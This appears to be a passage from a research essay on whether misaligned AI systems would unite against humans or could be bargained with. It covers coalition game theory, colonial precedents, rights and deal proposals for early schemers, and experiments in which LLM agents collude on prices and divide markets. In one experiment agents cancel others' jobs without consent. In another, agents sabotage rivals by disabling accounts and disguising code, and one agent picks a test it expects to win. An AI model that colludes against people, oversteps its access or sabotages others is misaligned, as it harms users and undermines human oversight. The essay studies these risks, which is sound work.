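A human bid too weak to break up the coalition might even help it by leaving A and B less to argue about. If w is 0.4, they can rule out any division more lopsided than 60 to 40, because humans could lure away whoever got the smaller share.

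Humans are still at risk when the core is empty, because a better offer can break up a deal between humans and A just as it can break up one between A and B. The bidding stops when some pair acts on its deal, and that pair could be A and B.

### What an alliance with humans is worth

The value of w depends on how likely humans and one AI system are to defeat the other, and on how much of the prize the fight would destroy. If the allies would win with probability 0.7 and the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, w is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and A and B have no stable division. If the probability of winning is 0.6 instead, w is 0.48 and a stable division exists. Humans are more valuable allies while they own the chips and power stations and can still switch systems off, and less valuable if the rejected system has already copied itself to machines they don't control.

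Whether humans can break up the coalition with a rival bid depends on trust as well as strength. Suppose A and B each think humans would pay what they promise with probability q, and that the other AI system would do so with probability r. A and B then have a stable division when w × q / r is at most 1/2. If w is 0.8 and they trust humans as much as they trust each other (q = r), no division is stable. But if q is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the result is about 0.44, so they have a stable division that a human bid can't break.

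Some AI safety writers think humans would be as natural an ally for an AI system as another AI. Two systems with unrelated goals have no loyalty to each other, so each should side with whoever offers more, which could be humans if they still have some power. These writers also expect systems that partly share human goals to side with humans, leaving the rest in an alliance of convenience like that of the Axis powers in the Second World War.

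Others, including Yudkowsky, reply that AI systems could form a coalition without loyalty or similar goals. Each system could model the partners it might be facing, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Humans can't predict an AI system's reasoning well enough to make their own cooperation depend on it, so the AI systems would have no reason to include them. If humans could make such predictions, they could bargain with a single system, or build one they knew would cooperate, so they wouldn't need to play several off against each other.

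This reply explains why humans couldn't join a deal that relied on mutual prediction, but other deals don't require it. An authority that grants amnesty to a cartel member publishes its terms and checks the evidence the firm hands over, without needing to model the firm's reasoning. This method would fail if B accused A in return and the evidence was too technical for humans to judge, which becomes more likely as the systems become more capable.

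### The argument from speed of negotiation

Another argument for expecting AI coalitions is that powerful parties exploit weaker ones because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster. This argument doesn't assume that the systems can predict or inspect each other. In its main example, two rival industrial nations visit a pre-industrial tribe. The tribe's leader tries to play them off against each other by leaking what each one says and offering to lead one of them into a trap. But the two nations share a long history and talk to each other far more often than to the leader, so each soon works out what the leader is doing, and they can settle on terms that leave the tribe out.

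Speed would matter most when the core is empty, because the result then depends on who can answer the latest offer. If A and B could exchange a hundred proposals and act on one before humans replied to the first, humans' ability to offer more would make little difference.

But humans could announce a reward in advance for any system that reports a conspiracy, as competition authorities do with amnesty, rather than answer each proposal as it comes. They can also talk to both systems openly, while A and B have to hide what they say to each other as long as humans run them. The systems' advantage in speed would be greatest after they escaped human control, when humans would also have less to offer.

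### The colonial record

Both sides appeal to the history of colonialism. People who expect AI systems to combine against humans point out that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. Their opponents reply that colonisers mostly competed, that local peoples took sides, and that some of those peoples did much better than others as a result.

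The Berlin Conference supports the first view. From November 1884 to February 1885, delegates from 14 states met to agree on rules for trade and territorial claims in Africa, and they invited no African rulers. Governments settled most of the borders in separate treaties over the following decades. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, but France withdrew. The division lasted about 30 years, until Germany's enemies seized its colonies during the First World War, too late to help the Africans whom the Europeans had conquered in the meantime.

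Other peoples gained from choosing an ally, at least for a time. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, he needed help against the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, supplied thousands of fighters, and Spain rewarded them with some self-government and other privileges. At first, Cortés negotiated through two interpreters, one translating between Spanish and Maya and the other between Maya and Nahuatl. Slow communication did not prevent the alliance, because each side had something the other needed. But the Tlaxcalans were siding with an invader against another local power. An AI system might likewise find human allies against other humans, so it may be a mistake to treat humans as a single player.

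For much of the first half of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois stayed neutral between Britain and France and received gifts and trade from both. They lost most of their leverage when Britain drove France out of Canada. Ethiopia did better. Emperor Menelik II bought weapons from several rival European powers, including Italy, and then defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia stayed independent for another 40 years.

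These cases suggest that it helps to have something a stronger power needs, and that the benefit may end when the rivalry does. They can't show how often such strategies work, because each side picks the examples that suit it. Humans would start from a better position than any colonised people, since they own the machines the AI systems run on.

### Offers of rights and trade

In the bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI and humanity, if the AI side has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, it expects to get 24 per cent of the original resources by fighting, and humans expect 56 per cent. Both therefore prefer any peaceful deal that gives the AI side between 24 and 44 per cent. But the AI side would want a larger share as its capabilities grew. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would want at least 48 per cent.

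Goldstein also thinks AI and humanity would lack focal points, the obvious limits that help enemies contain a war. Human armies can agree to stop at a coastline or spare each other's civilians, but AI systems may have no territory or civilians. Two AI systems might find it easier to settle on a boundary with each other than with humans, which would make humans less attractive allies.

Some of Goldstein's remedies would make it harder for AI systems to unite. Developers could build them to varied designs, so that they think differently and struggle to coordinate. Governments could give them political and legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with each other. Goldstein also suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, bringing AI systems into democratic politics, or giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica.

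Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have made a more detailed proposal about rights. They argue that, by default, humans and misaligned AI systems are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other. A right not to suffer needless harm would change little. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would allow many small trades, which together could be worth more to both sides than a war. Salib gives the example of an AI system that wants to find prime numbers with a limited supply of chips. Even if it could maintain its own servers better than people can, it might find more primes by using every chip for the search and paying people to do the maintenance.

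An AI system that profits from such trade would have something to lose by joining a coalition against humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about "A-corps", a proposed kind of corporation for AI agents. A-corps that benefit from trade would have their own reason to stop rogue AI systems, and courts could confiscate the assets of any A-corp that turned out to be misaligned.

Humans are worth having as an ally partly because they can switch AI systems off, and some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would outlaw the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that such rights would not make a shutdown procedure less safe or less feasible. A system might still resist an off-switch. Goldstein notes that an off-switch is hard to bargain over because accepting one makes the system less powerful.

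Trade protects humans only while they have something to sell. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, competition between AI systems for human partners raises the human share, but only up to the fraction of AI output that depends on humans. If AI systems could produce 95 per cent as much without people, that limit would be 5 per cent. Human groups that could all supply the same thing would also undercut each other until none gained from the deal. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems because such systems might need nothing from humans.

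Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about rivalry between AI systems too powerful for any government to punish. If people can move their production from one system's territory to another's, each system has a reason to take less from them. Suppose a system could take 100 units this year by seizing everything, but only 20 a year afterwards because people would leave. If it takes 60 a year instead, they stay, and it does better as long as it values next year's output more than half as much as this year's. This protection disappears if the systems collude. Thompson thinks even a single dominant system would leave people enough to keep them productive if it was patient, but that again assumes it wants what they produce.

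### Deals with systems that cannot win alone

Humans may get better terms from AI systems that are not yet powerful enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned system that hides its goals, has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and expects more capable systems to replace it. The system can either help humans make those later systems safe or, as in Carlsmith's example, help a later system take over and hope for a reward.

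Suppose a later system has a 40 per cent chance of taking over and would give the early system 5 per cent of the prize for its loyalty. The early system's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 per cent of the prize. If helping humans would cut the risk of a takeover to 20 per cent, humans could promise it between 2.5 and 25 per cent of the prize, due only if no takeover happened, and both would gain. If it thought humans were only 50 per cent likely to keep that promise, it would need an offer of at least 5 per cent to help them.

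Redwood Research thinks humans have a large advantage over the later system because they already exist and can agree on terms now. It compares the early system to someone who considers betraying their besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will reward them. Such traitors have a mixed record of being rewarded. A besieged city might also have too many potential traitors for the army to reward them all, while humans might need to reward only one or a few early systems.

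The price would be far lower for a system with diminishing returns, because a small payment could give it most of what it wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems this way in case they turn out to be misaligned. In its example, a system values x dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01x), so it values the whole universe hardly more than a few hundred dollars. It has a 50 per cent chance of taking over if it tries, and gets nothing if it fails. The table compares the payment it would need to stay loyal with what a linear system would need.

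| Chance that humans pay, in the system's view | Payment needed by a linear system | Payment needed by the risk-averse system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Just over 50% of the universe | $70 |
| 75% | Just over 67% of the universe | $110 |
| 51% | Just over 98% of the universe | $394 |
| Below 50% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. Forethought recommends paying far more, partly to allow for mistakes about how risk-averse the system is. Nobody yet knows whether developers could reliably train this risk aversion into a system whose other goals had gone wrong.

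Another AI system, B, could also buy the help of a risk-averse system, A, for a small payment. A would then choose between B and humans by which payment it thought it was more likely to receive. Suppose a takeover has a 60 per cent chance of success, and A is 80 per cent sure that B would pay it afterwards. A then has a 48 per cent chance of being paid by B, so humans could win A over with a modest sum if A was more than 48 per cent sure that they would pay. Forethought expects a risk-averse system to trust humans more, because an offer from anyone else might be a test, and whoever made it might not keep their word.

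### Whether AI systems would believe the offer

AI systems also have good reasons to doubt humans. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers largely control what the systems see and believe. *Being honest with AIs* adds that a system might fear that an offer to pay for evidence about its goals is only an experiment, and that it will give up the evidence and never be paid. Negotiating is also riskier for the system than for its developers because, as Redwood Research points out, the developers can keep whatever the system reveals, while the system will by default forget the conversation.

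Redwood Research suggests giving the money to a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI system's interests, so that the system has to trust the foundation instead of the company. The foundation would hold most of the payment until better tools could show whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Companies could also publish policies on when they will be honest with AI systems. Small payments also help, because a company can make them repeatedly and build a record of keeping its promises.

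B would have trouble getting A to believe its own promises, because A would know that B was lying to humans and breaking their laws. But B might not need A's trust if the two could arrange for each to hold enough power after the takeover to defend its share. Humans could in theory offer A the same kind of security, but they would be reluctant to give a misaligned system the means to harm them.

The size of the offer limits who can make it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, researchers or independent funders could start, on the grounds that political will is likely to be low. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes bargaining with AI as still far outside mainstream opinion. A small group could set up a fund for a system that wanted a few million dollars, but it could not credibly promise half the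 universe to a system that values resources linearly.

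## What experiments with present AI agents show about sharing

Researchers have had today's AI agents share markets, budgets and a codebase, but nobody has offered them a share of the world. Most of these agents are language models that receive a written role and goal, then repeatedly act and see the result. In the market experiments the goal is profit, so the agents resemble the members of a human cartel more than they resemble systems A and B, which have different goals.

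### Dividing a market without talking

In an early test, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, 2024) had two agents each run a firm that could make products A and B. Every round, the firms chose how many units of each product to make. Each product's price was $100 minus half the total number of units of it that the two firms made. In the main version, firm 1 could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The agents could not message each other. They saw the results of the last 15 rounds, kept notes for themselves, and played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

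If each firm maximises its own profit given what the other produces, both firms sell both products. They earn more if each sells only the product it makes cheaply.

| What the firms do in a round | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell both products | $1,444 | $1,444 |
| Each sells only its cheaper product | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Firm 2 also enters firm 1's market | $1,200 | $2,000 |

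Firm 2 could gain $200 by entering firm 1's market for one round. If firm 1 then went back to competing, firm 2 would lose $356 in every later round. Firm 2 should therefore stay out if it values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than 36 cents in this one.

Lin and colleagues measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. They also compared consumer surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay, with its level under competition. In a run with GPT-4.1, concentration reached 1 for both products, and buyers kept 73 per cent of the competitive surplus, compared with the 67 per cent they would have kept under full collusion. They tested six models, always pairing a model with itself. Many of the models divided the markets, but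 only a few also cut output enough to hurt buyers.

Agents can divide a market without gaining much from it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) chose this experiment to replicate in *Institutional AI*. They report that in the original, which used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the agents specialised almost completely in all 10 runs with unequal costs. But an agent often made about 80 units of its main product and 5 of the other. If the two firms do this with different main products, each product sells for $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than it would by competing.

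Agents never returned to a market they had left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. The agents may have had other reasons, such as the instruction that making very little or none of a product might sometimes be most profitable. However, one agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote that its rival's retreat had made it profitable to return.

The setting also leaves out the hardest part of dividing anything, which is getting one side to accept the smaller share. Neither firm has to, because the costs show which firm should take which product and both end up with the same profit. In one run, a cost difference of one dollar was enough to produce a division.

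In their own runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used newer models from three developers, pairing copies of the same model (matched pairs) and models from different developers (mixed pairs). They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' sales departed from the competitive pattern. Without any rules against collusion, half of the 90 runs received the top grade, which they call severe. Mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and matched pairs 3.0, so agents from rival developers found a division as readily as copies of one model did. This is some evidence that separate training doesn't prevent AI systems from coordinating, though only on a division as obvious as this one.

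A written ban on collusion hardly helped, and collusion was still severe in 44 per cent of runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then added a monitoring program that could fine a firm up to a round's profit and suspend it for repeated offences. Severe collusion fell to 6 per cent of runs.

### Which differences break up collusion

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, deliberately made the agents differ. The agents were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, acting as sellers with a cost of $1 a unit. They set prices each round, and buyers gradually moved towards cheaper sellers. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was $1.92. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or suggested that they cooperate.

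The researchers instructed patient agents to value the next round's profit at 95 per cent of this round's, and impatient agents to ignore future profit. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
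| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and trained Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Larger and smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
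| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

The results for patience and data fit Fearon's model, in which a deal is easier to enforce if the parties care about the future and detect cheating quickly. In one run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices kept its price at $1.60 whatever the other seller did. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at $1.55.

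Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, an older kind of program that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The language model held its price steady to invite cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own price to protect its sales. Although both were patient and sought profit, they failed to cooperate because they had no common way to signal their intentions.

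A difference in ability had the opposite effect. The smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, changed its price often at first, while the larger one kept its price fairly steady. The smaller model gradually learned to follow, and the two ended up almost as far above the competitive price as two equal models, though they took more than twice as long to get there. Unequal ability can help a coalition in this way because it suggests who should lead, which leaves one less thing to disagree about.

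The leader also took a little more of the profit. Applying the study's demand formula to prices from one typical run of each kind shows how the sellers divided their profits.

| Pair | Seller with the lower price | Its share of joint profit | Other seller's gain over competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller model | Larger model | 53% | 34% |
| Patient and impatient | Impatient | 53% | 18% |
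| Unequal data | Better-informed | 53% | 11% |

In each pair, the lower-earning seller still made more than it would have under competition, so it had no reason to start a price war over the difference. But a 53 to 47 split is only mildly unequal, and these runs don't show whether an agent would have accepted 70 to 30, the split that led many of the Munich students to fight their allies.

The figures for larger groups need correcting because they use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those figures, three agents priced 46 per cent above the competitive price, four priced 23 per cent above it, and five priced about 15 per cent above it, even though the five failed to settle on a common price.

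Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, in five runs per condition. Prices were higher than before, and differences between the agents again reduced them. Two patient agents priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 36 per cent for agents with unequal patience and 42 per cent for agents with unequal data. The patient pair's price, $2.31, was well above the $1.92 that would maximise joint profit. At $2.31 the formula gives each seller only about 7 per cent more profit than competition would, while at $2.00, the price set by the pair with unequal patience, it gives nearly 50 per cent more. The difference in patience lowered the price but raised the sellers' profits, so a higher price is a poor guide to how well agents are cooperating.

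GPT-5-mini also behaved inconsistently when told not to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a simple instruction lowered prices to about cost in three of four conditions and to roughly the competitive level in the fourth. In the market-division experiment, the same model's average grade worsened from 2.9 to 3.6 under the written ban. An agent can obey a ban on price-fixing by charging less, but it may not recognise that giving up a product is also a way to collude.

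### High prices that nobody enforces

When two agents both charge a high price, they may have an agreement in which each would punish the other for undercutting, or each may charge it out of habit. To distinguish the two, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare what its rival does next in the two versions. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, to $1.63, a rival that enforces the high price will cut its own in response. Even without an agreement, a rival that only wants to maximise that round's profit would follow about a third of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and check whether the cut loses money for the seller that made it.

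Of nine language-model agents that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched the cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many agents wrote about price wars or retaliation when explaining their choices, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. So the notes that Keppo and colleagues' agents wrote about avoiding price wars are weak evidence that those agents would have fought one.

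Some agents had simply settled on a number. When Tran and Yu multiplied every money amount in the market by ten, a profit-seeker should have multiplied its prices by ten too, but six of seven agents shifted their prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. The three sellers who agreed on $2.00 in the earlier experiment may be another case, because $2.00 is a round number and twice their cost, as well as exactly the price that maximises joint profit for three sellers.

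Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding them for profit, and found that what an agent learned depended on whom it practised against:

- Agents that practised against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rivals.
- Agents that practised against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high. Paired with a copy, they charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither copy reacted when the other cut its price, so cheating paid.
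- Agents that practised against a rival that often cheated learned to match its cuts. Paired with a copy, they could reach the same price and the same profit. In four of nine training runs, a 10 per cent cut also lost money for the cheat.

The last two kinds of pair look identical until one member cheats. Even the pairs that enforced their price did so weakly enough that price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. None of the language models discovered on its own that a costly price war would have deterred the cheating rival, because they almost never tried one. They could learn this when the researchers forced price wars into their training, but they mostly used the tactic only in situations like those in training.

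The reason the price is high matters a great deal to a coalition that has to survive a member's temptation to cheat, though it makes no difference to customers. Agents like these would keep to a division as long as none of them happened to test it. But the models Tran and Yu trained are tiny by current standards, and the test could miss an agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes a lasting one. Tran and Yu also caution that agents that can negotiate or have longer memories might collude in ways their markets did not allow.

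### Agents that can bargain

Agents with a private channel collude sooner. The AI company Anthropic placed three to eight of its Claude agents in a pricing game, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one had already offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", that is, to divide the market. Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. By contrast, the five DeepSeek agents failed to settle in 1,000 rounds. The Claude agents were more capable and had clearer signals, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

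All of those sellers stood to gain from the same high price. A buyer and a seller haggling over one item are in the same position as A and B negotiating shares, since the price only determines how the gain is divided between them.

AI agents can split gains unevenly. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a buyer and a seller could both accept any price from $225,000 to $235,000. People usually settled near the middle, at about $230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. Under the same restriction, every model that played the buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Two of the models gave away their lowest acceptable price early when they played the seller, and GPT-4.1-mini conceded with almost no resistance. Such agents will seldom fail to agree, but only because one of them hardly bargains. Two stubborn agents might do worse, as agents that made incompatible demands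 did in the earlier game of Chicken.

More capable models seem to bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents negotiate supply contracts and compared them with theoretical rational bargainers, who agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. The more capable agents captured more of the available surplus and less often signed contracts that left them worse off than no deal. This supports the view that better reasoning helps agents find deals. But because weaker agents sometimes accept bad contracts, a high rate of agreement among today's models may partly reflect their mistakes.

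### Sharing a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each worked for a different person and had to share a resource too small for all of them. In the main experiment, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight on a common budget. In one case, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (units of AI-generated text), but the budget was 100 million. The agents could message each other, start jobs, and cancel anyone's jobs. Each group's score was the value of the work it finished, as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would have achieved.

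| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot talk | 7% | 2% |

Disputes over shares explain only part of this. Many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the proportion that acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Others spent tokens on jobs they did not finish. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, and the agents had no shared rule for doing so.

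Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment could not punish one another in any lasting way, so an agent that seized part of the budget faced little penalty. Opus 5 agents spread the results more evenly among their users than Sonnet 5 or GPT agents did.

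The groups did much better with a leader. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With four or eight users, groups with this leader did better than even the single agent that acted for everyone. The leader was somewhat like a jointly built successor, but the researchers had written its instructions. The agents never had to agree on how much each agent's jobs should count, the step A and B would find hardest.

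In another experiment, agents had to split the cost of a booking so that their users' payments added up to the total. Sometimes a user offered to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less. Groups of separate agents honoured these and similar requests about half as often as a single agent did. The message nearly always reached the agent that made the booking, but often after it had paid. A check that stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages fixed most of the failed cases. Theories of coalitions tend to leave out such mistakes. *Does the grand coalition form?*, for instance, assumes that players have no private information and make no mistakes, and notes that under these assumptions an agreement that is hard to leave can never become a trap.

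These failures are only limited reassurance about the risk of AI coalitions. The agents performed badly because they were inattentive, started too early or did too little, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults. An agent that reads its messages and ranks jobs sensibly will be more useful to its owner, but also better at dividing a prize with other agents.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

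The profit-seeking agents differed in patience, information and skill, but not in their ultimate goals. Conflict reduced their earnings for a while, but they kept trading because no seller could permanently remove another from the market. Anthropic came closer to a conflict of goals by giving three copies of the same model incompatible tasks. Each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one could succeed, so they could not divide the prize.

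Anthropic ran 120 contests between AI agents per model, each lasting up to four hours. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most contests either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never resolved. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access.

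In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test how fast the program ran in each language and let the agent with the fastest version keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set.

An agreed contest resembles a lottery over an indivisible prize, and the losers here stopped fighting even though they could have continued. But an agent instructed to translate a program into Go probably doesn't care about Go the way a misaligned system might care about paperclips, and it can reasonably conclude that its user would not want it to keep fighting over the choice of language. Many of the truces also included a request for a human to step in, which is the one form of arbitration that a coalition against humans could not use.

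Training may also partly explain the truces. A LessWrong post about the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, notes that it is unclear whether this behaviour emerged unprompted or whether Anthropic trained its models to cooperate. If training produced it, misaligned systems might not share it. But they could also retain it, in which case the same training that stops agents from wrecking a shared codebase would make it easier for misaligned systems to settle their differences.

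The agents had little to lose. If Anthropic's models locked an agent out, it lost at most a few hours' work on one program, and it had no reason to fear what the winner would do next with the codebase.
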